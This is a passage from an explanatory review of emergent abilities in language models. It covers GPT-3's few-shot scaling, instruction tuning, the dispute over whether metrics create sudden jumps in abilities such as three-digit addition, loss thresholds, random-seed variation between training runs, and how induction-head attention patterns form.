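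Brown and colleagues say that the gap in performance between prompts with and without examples "often grows" with model size, but it does not always. On a set of trivia questions, examples added 15.7 points at 13 billion parameters but only 6.9 at 175 billion, because the largest model already answered 64.3% correctly without them. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, examples reduced the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% and raised the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%. They still lowered accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters and raised it at every size from 2.7 billion up. Someone who had tried this test with a model the size of GPT-2 could easily have concluded that examples were a bad idea.

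### Sudden, or gradual and noticed late?

With 32 examples, the average SuperGLUE score rose by about 2.5 points per doubling of model size up to 13 billion parameters, and by about 1.7 points per doubling after that. The last row of the table looks like a jump because the largest model is about 13 times the size of the one before it, while most of the other steps are only about a doubling. Brown and colleagues also averaged 42 benchmarks and found that scores improved steadily without examples as model size increased, and faster with them, though they caution that this average is not a rigorous measure.

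*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a 2020 essay, also found that most categories of GPT-3's benchmarks improve at similar and fairly steady rates. The main exceptions are unscrambling words, arithmetic, and a deliberately difficult test of whether one statement follows from another. On the first part of that last test, the seven smaller models stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing, however many examples they were given, and the largest reached 36.8% with 50 examples. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found that, across models of 36 sizes, overall performance on two large collections of tasks rose with scale in a fairly smooth S-shaped curve.

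Whether a change looks sudden can also depend on the prompt. When Brown and colleagues asked for translations from Romanian into English without giving an example, models with up to 1.3 billion parameters had a BLEU score of about 3, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 16.3, and the next size up scored 8.3. With one example, the 350-million-parameter model already scored 15.4 and the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 26.3. The smaller models could therefore already translate Romanian, and the jump at 2.7 billion parameters was in how well the model responded to an instruction without an example.

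This suggests that people were partly late to notice the ability. The 1.3-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 series, which is slightly smaller than GPT-2, also answered 9.7% of the Natural Questions correctly when given 64 examples, more than twice GPT-2's 4.1%. The comparison isn't exact, since the prompts differed and OpenAI trained the GPT-3 series on more text, including text in other languages. But it means that some of the improvement between GPT-2 and GPT-3 came from data and prompts rather than size.

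A gradual rise can still be hard to forecast. Suppose someone in 2019 had tried to predict GPT-3's score on Natural Questions from GPT-2's results. The largest version of GPT-2 was about 13 times the size of the smallest and answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly. A model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, should score about 10% if every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points, and about 87% if it multiplies the score by the same factor. Both rules fit the 2019 figures for the smallest and largest versions perfectly. GPT-3 scored 29.9% with 64 examples in its prompt.

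The Stanford paper is right that control by prompting improved enormously between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that the size of the improvement would have been hard to predict. On most tasks, though, GPT-2 already had some of this ability. Its scores were low but part of a rising trend, and the ability became useful to the public only once scores had risen far enough.

### Techniques that harm small models

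Some techniques for improving a model's answers seem to work only above a certain model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) counts such a technique as an emergent ability if it has no effect or does harm until the model is large enough.

*Chain-of-thought prompting* is a well-known method in which the prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Computation per token is limited, so spreading a long calculation over many tokens helps. On mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only once training compute reached about 10^23 FLOP. The first model to benefit was a version of Google's LaMDA with 68 billion parameters.

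A threshold like this can arise even if the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a model gets a five-step problem right 15% of the time when it answers immediately. If it writes out the steps and gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes all five only 8% of the time, so writing out the steps lowers its accuracy. If its accuracy per step gradually rises to 90%, it completes all five 59% of the time, and writing them out helps a great deal.

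Developers introduced *instruction tuning* because GPT-3 responded much better to examples than to instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that instructions without examples may look too unlike the text the model was trained on. They took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model on the result. They sorted the datasets into 12 types of task and tested the model only on types left out of its fine-tuning. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples.

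The instructions themselves mattered, since fine-tuning on the same tasks without them worked substantially worse. Tuning didn't help much when the task was already to finish a sentence or paragraph, where an instruction adds little.

They then repeated the experiment at five sizes. Instruction tuning improved performance on new types of task for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, and reduced it for those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity, whereas the large models had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general. They tested no model between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so the size at which instruction tuning starts to help could be anywhere in that range.

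### Smaller models that learned to follow instructions

A month later a different team, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), reported the opposite for small models in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model, T0, on a similar mixture of tasks and tested it on four types of task left out of the training. With no examples in the prompt, T0 matched or beat every size of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, although the largest GPT-3 model was about 16 times its size. Fine-tuning also improved a 3-billion-parameter version, well below the size at which fine-tuning had harmed LaMDA.

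If anything, the comparison with GPT-3 puts T0 at a disadvantage, because Sanh and colleagues reported T0's median score over many wordings, whereas Brown and colleagues had reported GPT-3's score on one wording for each dataset. When Sanh and colleagues tried ten wordings of one test on GPT-3, the original wording scored 58.8% and the other nine had a median of 53%, barely better than guessing. GPT-3's ability to follow plain instructions evidently depended rather heavily on how they were worded.

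Sanh and colleagues point to two differences that might explain why their small models benefited and LaMDA's did not. The first is that T0 started from T5, which has a different design, with an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the answer. Google had trained T5 mostly to fill in missing pieces of text, and only briefly to predict the next token. The second difference is the prompts. Sanh and colleagues had 36 contributors from eight countries write them, and encouraged variety. In one prompt, the writer claims to be a Quora administrator and asks whether two questions are similar enough to merge. Raising the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 improved the median score on 8 of 11 datasets, whereas adding templates had made almost no difference to FLAN.

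Training compute could explain why instruction tuning helped the larger T0 and harmed the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA, but it does not explain why the smaller T0 also improved. In their 2022 survey, Wei and colleagues put the 11-billion-parameter T5 at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly five times the 7 × 10^21 used for LaMDA. But if compute is proportional to parameters, the 3-billion-parameter T5 behind the smaller T0 used about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, close to LaMDA's total, and had fewer than half as many parameters. Neither team varied the design and the prompts separately, so we can't tell from their experiments which of the two was responsible.

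The survey acknowledges the T0 result and says that the scale at which an ability appears is not "an immutable property of the ability", since better data, for example, might lower it. Its list of thresholds supports this. Fine-tuning a model to write out its intermediate results helped it add eight-digit numbers starting at 40 million parameters and about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. Chain-of-thought prompting began to help with word problems only at roughly 1,500 times as much compute. Fine-tuning can't explain the whole difference, because addition repeats a few simple rules while word problems require understanding of language. But a model evidently doesn't need tens of billions of parameters to benefit from writing out its steps.

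### Small models in 2025 and 2026

Later small models have lowered both thresholds much further. Alibaba's Qwen3 series, released in 2025, includes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that follows instructions and can write out its reasoning before it answers. It only predicts the next token, as GPT-3 and LaMDA do, so a small model doesn't need T5's design to do these things.

Such models have few parameters but can still take a lot of compute to train. At six operations per parameter per token, training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reports for Qwen3, takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is as much as was used to train the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA model with which chain-of-thought prompting first improved results. The number of parameters needed fell by a factor of more than 100, but in this instance the compute hardly changed. Similarly, GPT-3,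 Gopher and Chinchilla first did substantially better than guessing on a broad test of academic knowledge at sizes from 70 to 280 billion parameters, but all with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Some thresholds described in parameters may therefore be thresholds in training compute, which developers can reach with a small model by training it for longer.

Training seems to affect the size threshold more for some abilities than for others. Wei and colleagues suggest that answering questions from memory may require enough parameters to hold a compressed version of the knowledge. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this, since knowledge depended mostly on model size even when reasoning did not. The size threshold for knowledge is therefore probably due largely to the ability itself. The thresholds of 2021 and 2022 for following instructions and reasoning in steps resulted mostly from the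 training recipes of the time, and a forecaster who took them as fixed would have expected these abilities only in very large models.

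## Three-digit addition and the dispute over sudden abilities

GPT-3's performance mostly improved steadily with size, but arithmetic was one of the exceptions. Accuracy on three-digit addition stayed close to zero through most of the series and then reached 80% in the largest model, which made it a standard example of an ability that appears suddenly. Critics reply that only the score changed suddenly, because of how the testers marked the answers.

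### The addition test

Brown and colleagues showed each model some solved examples, then asked it to add pairs of whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 999. They used 2,000 problems and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. Ganguli and colleagues, summarising these results, report that every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 1%, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. They compare the shape of the graph to a hockey stick.

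The largest model had not simply memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake one would expect if it were attempting the calculation.

With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, but only about 25% of four-digit and 10% of five-digit ones. Its accuracy also depended on the prompt. On four-digit addition, it scored 4% with no examples and 14% with one, and putting commas in the numbers changed its results.

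### What counts as emergent

Wei and colleagues, in their 2022 survey, call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Performance stays near chance until models reach some critical scale, then rises well above chance. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. The idea goes back to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large systems have properties one cannot work out simply from their parts.

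"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists the threshold for three-digit addition and subtraction as 13 billion parameters, and for four and five digits as 175 billion. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 got more than nine in ten three-digit additions wrong. The paper also lists TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common falsehood. Its makers chose the questions to be hard for GPT-3, and no GPT-3 model did better than guessing. Small versions of DeepMind's Gopher also did no better than guessing, but the version with 280 billion parameters scored more than 20 percentage points above it.

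A third example is a BIG-bench test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 and LaMDA both scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until GPT-3's accuracy rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and LaMDA's at about 10^23. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model, beat guessing on 14 BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models with more parameters and more training compute had not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's better training data and its splitting of numbers into separate digits may have helped.

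People who call an ability emergent usually mean both that it appeared sharply and that nobody could have predicted when it would appear. These claims are separate, since water boils suddenly but at a known temperature, and a share price can drift gradually to a level that nobody foresaw.

### How exact match can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. They start from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, they suppose that the loss per token for a model with N parameters is

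L(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, that probability is p = e^(−L(N)), which also rises smoothly with N.

Now suppose that an answer takes n steps, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that a mistake in one step makes mistakes in the others neither more nor less likely. The chance of a completely correct answer is then p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. About half of the sums in the addition test have four digits, so n = 4 is a reasonable illustration:

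| Chance p that a step is right | Chance that all four are right | Average number of wrong steps | GPT-3 model with about this accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1% | 2.7 | best below 6 billion parameters (at most 1%) |
| 0.53 | 8% | 1.9 | 13 billion |
| 0.95 | 81% | 0.2 | 175 billion |

The chance per step rises by at least 9 percentage points per doubling of model size between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 11 points per doubling between 13 and 175 billion. On this account, the model improves fairly steadily, and exact-match scoring makes the improvement look sudden. The wide gap in size between the two largest models makes it look more sudden still.

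These values of p were calculated backwards from the accuracies, so they show only that the explanation is possible. Other results from the same test show that the formula is too simple. If the largest model got each digit right 95% of the time whatever the length of the numbers, it would get about 77% of five-digit answers right. Its actual accuracy on four-digit addition, where about half of the answers have five digits, was about 25%. Longer sums must make each step harder, or mistakes must depend on each other in some other way. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the steps are not independent. Their argument needs only p to rise smoothly with model size for sums of a given length, but establishing that requires measuring p.

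### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues used OpenAI's online service to test GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply at the largest size. Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer. By this measure the models improved gradually, and because the outputs hadn't changed, the difference could only come from the scoring.

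This is good evidence that partial credit makes the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic less abrupt, but weaker evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth, because it covers only four models and the largest is 26 times the size of the next. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) also point to irregularities in the partial-credit curves in their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

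Other companies' models were not open to such queries, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if a model family gains an ability suddenly, the jump should appear under every reasonable metric. Possible jumps appeared under at most five of the 39 metrics in use. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Jason Wei had compiled by hand appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, and the jumps mostly did not appear under the other metrics. This comparison matters because the two metrics are natural choices for most tasks, so their large share alone would prove little.

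That result partly depends on what counts as a jump. The researchers divided the range of a task's scores by the typical change between models of neighbouring size. According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers counted a jump only if this ratio was above 100. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. The hand-compiled list doesn't depend on this cut-off and supports the same conclusion.

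Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose to show that a metric alone can create them. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. In another experiment, networks learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size, but a jump appeared when a network scored only if it classified every character in a set correctly.

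They also warn that, with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, some combinations will appear to show jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million. Their figures multiply to only 88,000, but that is still enough for the warning to hold. They add that their results do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### Abilities too weak for a small test to find

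A test with few questions can make a weak ability look like none. Suppose a model gets 0.1% of all possible problems right. On a test of 100 questions, the chance that it gets every one wrong is 0.999^100, or about 90%. A tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

Exact-match scoring makes this worse. If a model's chance of getting each of four digits right doubles from 10% to 20%, its chance of getting all four right rises sixteenfold, from 0.01% to 0.16%, but it would probably still score zero on 100 questions.

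When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems, every GPT-3 model did better than chance on both arithmetic tasks, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^n implies. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also found that small models improve consistently in ways conventional evaluations miss. By definition, an emergent ability is absent in smaller models, but these results show that a score of zero doesn't establish absence.

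Berti and colleagues object that the jump remained even with the larger test sets. The graphs of these results use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 0.1% to 1% looks as large as a rise from 10% to 100%. On the longer answers, accuracy still rose from below 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest. Both sides are partly right, because the small models could do a little arithmetic and the largest could do much more.

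Test set size is also less of a problem for Brown and colleagues' original results than for many others, because they used 2,000 problems. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% would score zero on that many problems only about 14% of the time.

### Jumps on multiple-choice tests

Wei and colleagues had considered a version of the metric argument before it appeared in full. They agreed that exact match can make small improvements look like a jump, but called this at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where the model makes a single choice and errors can't compound over several steps. Ganguli and colleagues report that on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the largest scored 60%.

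Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice grading is discontinuous. If a model's probability for the correct option rises from 24% to 26%, that option may become the model's top choice, and the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. This explains a jump on one question, but a benchmark averages the scores on thousands of questions. The average should rise gradually unless the correct option becomes the top choice at about the same model size on most questions.

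They also tested the explanation on LaMDA, using BIG-bench tasks where its multiple-choice score had jumped. They replaced that score with the *Brier score*, which sums the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). Lower is better, and small changes in probability cause small changes in the score. Under this metric the jumps disappeared.

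However, a Brier score can improve smoothly without the model becoming more accurate. On questions with four options, a model that put all its confidence in one option at random would score 1.5 on average, while a model that gave every option 25% would score 0.75. A model could therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident. Only an improvement below 0.75 has to reflect some knowledge of the subject.

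Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, explain the flat part of such curves differently. They sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell at first and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped, and then improved steadily. The two patterns cancelled out at first, so the overall score hardly moved until both were rising. If this is common, a flat average can hide changes that a forecaster could find by scoring easy and hard questions separately.

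### Why smooth loss did not give a date

Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks with sudden gains. The loss fell steadily even among models too small to beat guessing, which supports the view that something was improving before the scores rose. But the loss curves did not indicate the scale at which accuracy would begin to rise, which a forecaster needs to know.

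Loss can fall without any progress on the task. Suppose a small model doesn't recognise a question as multiple-choice and gives the correct letter a probability of 1%. A larger one has learned that the answer must be A, B, C or D and gives each letter 25%. The loss on the correct letter has dropped from 4.6 to 1.4, but the larger model still does no better than chance at choosing among the four answers.

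Arithmetic looks more promising, since a forecaster could extend the smooth curve for p and raise the result to the power n to predict exact-match accuracy. But raising p to a power magnifies errors, so even a good forecast of p can leave great uncertainty about long tasks. If the forecast for p is 0.90 and the true value is 0.95, the predicted accuracy on a four-step task is 66% instead of 81%, which may be close enough. On a 50-step task, it is 0.5% instead of 8%.

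### When only the whole answer is useful

Choosing a smoother metric does not change what a model is useful for. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If a model answers 2724, the token edit distance may be small, but the answer is wrong by 7,000. Someone paying an invoice gains nothing from the three correct digits. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attacker who needs ten steps may fail after completing nine. In such cases exact match measures what people care about, and a sudden rise in exact match is a sudden rise in usefulness or danger.

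For other uses, such as drafting a translation, partial credit reflects the output's value quite well, because a translator can correct a few mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on human preferences, and say they know of no studies on whether people's judgements of quality change suddenly. A sensible tester would probably use partial credit to follow progress and exact match to judge its consequences.

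### Abilities that appear at a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether abilities depend on a model's loss rather than its size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks. Copies with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

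On eight benchmarks, including reading comprehension and trivia, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. On these, all three models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores rose. Du and colleagues were surprised that such different tasks had the same threshold, and suggested that these four are harder than the rest.

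They also repeated the two exam tests with continuous metrics. The probability that the models assigned to the correct answer stayed flat and then rose at the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving every option equal probability. These results are stronger evidence against the metric argument than the original exam scores, but they cover only the two multiple-choice tests. The mathematics problems were scored only by exact match, so the metric may still explain part of the pattern there.

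On the basis of these results, Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. A threshold in loss implies one in size. If L∞ is the irreducible loss and the loss for N parameters is L∞ + (N0/N)^α, where N0 and α are constants, it falls below a threshold η once

N ≥ N0·(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This helps explain why small models trained for longer passed thresholds that had seemed to require large models. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a much smaller experiment, in which models had to resume a sequence from earlier in the input. Larger models learned this after fewer training examples, but models of most sizes learned it at about the same loss.

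A forecaster could use such a threshold, but only after some model had crossed it. A small change in the threshold also greatly changes the model size needed to reach it. With an irreducible loss of 1.8 and an exponent of 0.35, a threshold of 2.1 instead of 2.2 would require a model 2.3 times as large. Du and colleagues also warn that losses are not comparable between models trained on different text or with different tokens, so the 2.2 threshold does not apply to all models.

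Models with the same loss on the same text can still have different abilities. In an experiment described by Berti and colleagues, Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to teach it new languages, including Basque. One version was trained only on text in the new language, while the other's training text included 20% English. The two ended with almost the same loss in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. The version trained without English had quickly lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Loss thresholds are therefore most reliable for models trained on the same mixture of data.

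### Is the change sharp?

Recent reviews disagree about how much of the sharpness is real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Wei and colleagues' definition, then presents Schaeffer and colleagues' reply that the measures underlying the jumps change smoothly. Berti and colleagues accept that metrics account for some jumps but conclude that others persist. They cite tasks such as translating from French, where jumps appeared even under metrics that give partial credit. The translation example is not decisive, because its metric was BLEU, and Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that BLEU falls sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

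Better evidence comes from an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), also described by Berti and colleagues, that mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies in the mixture, models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above that threshold, they learned the facts. The change was sharp even in a continuous measure, the loss on held-out text. The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity, which training devotes to whatever reduces the loss most. On this account, the model learns common patterns in web text first and stores rare facts only if it has enough capacity left.

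By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in a much broader sample, according to Berti and colleagues. They analysed 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. But fitting one curve to thousands of models with different training data will blur any thresholds that model families reach at different sizes, and the statistical method they used fits smooth curves. Their finding is good evidence against a universal size at which an ability appears, but weaker evidence on whether a single family can change suddenly. Differences between training runs that vary only in their random seed may also explain some of the conflicting results.

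Exact-match accuracy on three-digit addition does rise sharply, but the underlying skill probably grew much more gradually. On MMLU and C-Eval, the evidence favours a real change at the threshold, where flat scores start to climb gradually rather than jump. The facts that Gu and colleagues studied are the clearest case of a sharp change that remains under any choice of metric.

### Is it unpredictable?

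A curve may not have been predictable in advance, even if it looks smooth once the results are in. Schaeffer and colleagues correctly predicted how a change of metric or a larger test set would affect the scores, but they already had access to the largest GPT-3 model and did not use the small models to forecast its accuracy. Their work shows that continuous metrics and large test sets would give forecasters a better chance.

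Sharp changes can also be predictable. Gu and colleagues derived a formula in which the share of biographies needed falls as a power of model size, so in principle one could find the threshold for small models and calculate it for a large one. Ruan and colleagues' forecasts from other benchmark scores also did well on several BIG-bench tasks with reported jumps. The claim that emergent abilities cannot be predicted therefore seems too strong, though one cannot predict them by extending a flat line of near-zero scores. In 2020, most people had only such scores for three-digit addition.

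The size threshold for addition has since fallen, as have the thresholds for following instructions and reasoning in steps. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested models on simple addition without fine-tuning them for arithmetic. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got every problem right, and OLMo 2 with 7 billion got 99% right. The problems may have been easier than Brown and colleagues', but both models are smaller than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that scored 8%.

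Large models still make errors when adding long numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports tests of models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on sums of numbers with up to 100 digits, using 100 problems for each length. Most models got a noticeable share of 20-digit sums wrong, and all except a version of Gemini that could run code fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew longer. Errors in carrying or aligning digits accounted for 63% of GPT-5's mistakes and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each digit right would get 82% of 20-digit answers right and 37% of 100-digit ones. Because whether such a model "can add" depends on the length of the sum, a forecast of when the ability will appear has to specify the length and the accuracy required.

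## Identical training runs that end with different abilities

Every training run starts with random parameter values and goes through the text in a random order. The computer generates both from a number called the *random seed*, so changing only the seed gives a new run with the same design, data and settings. Most graphs of ability against model size show a single run at each size, so a sudden jump may be partly due to chance if another seed would have given a different result.

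### Hundreds of runs at one size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested this on models small enough to train hundreds of times. In one task, the models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers, which requires a method that works on longer numbers than those seen in training. To make this feasible, the researchers added position hints and had the models write answers backwards, starting from the units. They trained 200 models of each size, changing only the seed.

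At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one with high accuracy on the 40-digit sums and one with low accuracy. As models grew, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose, mostly gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, and a researcher who trains one model per size will probably get something close to the most common result.

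The split could have come from exact-match scoring, so Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes smoothly as the model improves. The runs still fell into two groups on this measure.

Models still needed a minimum size to succeed. Models process text through a stack of layers, and successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers. In a similar task, which required counting further than in training, every one-layer model failed, however wide its layer. But these minimum sizes were well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded, so a developer who trains one model and sees it fail can't conclude that models of that size are unable to learn the task.

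On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the models got wider. Accuracy among successful runs improved throughout, so the dip came entirely from a lower chance of success.

### How one run per size can show a jump

Suppose that a successful run scores 90% on some task and a failed run scores 2%, and that the chance of success rises steadily with model size. Two researchers each train one model per size, with different seeds:

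| Relative size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Researcher A's runs | Researcher B's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 46% | 90% | 2% |
| 8 | 70% | 64% | 90% | 2% |
| 16 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% |

Both researchers see a sudden jump, but one sees it at four times the model size. The average over many runs rises by about 18 points at every step. With these chances, a set of five single runs shows one clean jump about 57% of the time. About 41% of the time, a larger model fails after a smaller one succeeds, which most people would attribute to a mistake in training.

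This complicates both sides of the dispute over sudden abilities. Each model either has the ability or lacks it, whatever the metric, but the size at which the jump appears depends partly on chance. A forecaster in this situation should predict the probability that a training run produces the ability, which changes smoothly with model size and can in principle be extrapolated.

### Do ordinary language models split too?

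Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a trained model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers. They did this with 80 different sets of random numbers, each time training the model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

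When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored close to zero because the models didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more, where 25% is the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10%. The runs also fell into separate groups by their loss on the MMLU answers, but their ordinary training losses formed a single smooth distribution, so a developer watching the training loss would not have seen the split.

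This result is suggestive, but the experiment was very different from training 80 models from scratch. Most of the model was the same in every run, and the runs that succeeded had mainly learned to give a valid answer.

A third experiment trained models from scratch on simple English sentences and had them turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one, but only the second is correct English. The wrong rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most of the 80 runs with six layers followed the correct rule on every test sentence, but some followed the wrong one on every sentence. The runs with three layers all scored around 70%.

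The seed seems to matter much less on standard benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a series of openly available language models trained on about 300 billion tokens. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both of which had loss spikes during training.

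Runs with similar average scores still gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found a value of about 0.5. If two runs would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62% of them. An average over many questions can therefore be stable even though the seed affects which questions a model gets right. The split into success and failure probably matters most for narrow skills that depend on finding one particular method.

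### What an attention pattern is

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of models from the same 50 Pythia runs to find out what changes when a skill appears.

Pythia and nearly all current language models are *transformers*. Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on the weighted average of the information at those positions. A head's *attention pattern* is its full set of weights for a text. Before training, a head spreads its weight fairly evenly, but after training it may put nearly all the weight on one position, such as the previous token.

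Two such heads in different layers can complete a repeated phrase. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* records at the position of "Lovelace" that "Ada" came before it. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the second "Ada" gives most of its weight to the position marked as following "Ada" and copies the token there, so the model predicts "Lovelace". This works for any pair of tokens, including ones that never appeared together in training, which is why researchers think induction heads contribute to learning from examples in the prompt.

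The arrangement may also explain why the ability can appear quickly. Neither head is much use for this purpose without the other. If both spread their weight evenly over 100 tokens, each passes on 1% of the relevant information, and the two together pass on 0.01%, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. Once one head improves, improving the other helps more, and the two can develop together rapidly.

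### Transplanting attention patterns

Baherwani and colleagues gave each Pythia model a series of numbers followed by the same series without its last number, and checked whether its top prediction was the missing number. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten seeds learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, though at different times in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Other seeds at these two sizes might still fail, because even if each seed had only a 74% chance of learning the task, all ten would learn it about one time in 20.

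The probability the model gave to the right number stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. The rise was therefore quick compared with the whole of training, but it could have been gradual between the two checkpoints.

To test whether attention patterns caused the change, the researchers gave the same prompt to the last checkpoint without the skill and the first one with it. They replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier checkpoint with the pattern from the later one, left all the parameters unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for every head, then replaced the patterns of the 16 heads that had raised the probability most, all at once. This gave the earlier checkpoint most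 of the later one's performance. Two of the heads had clear roles, one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied.

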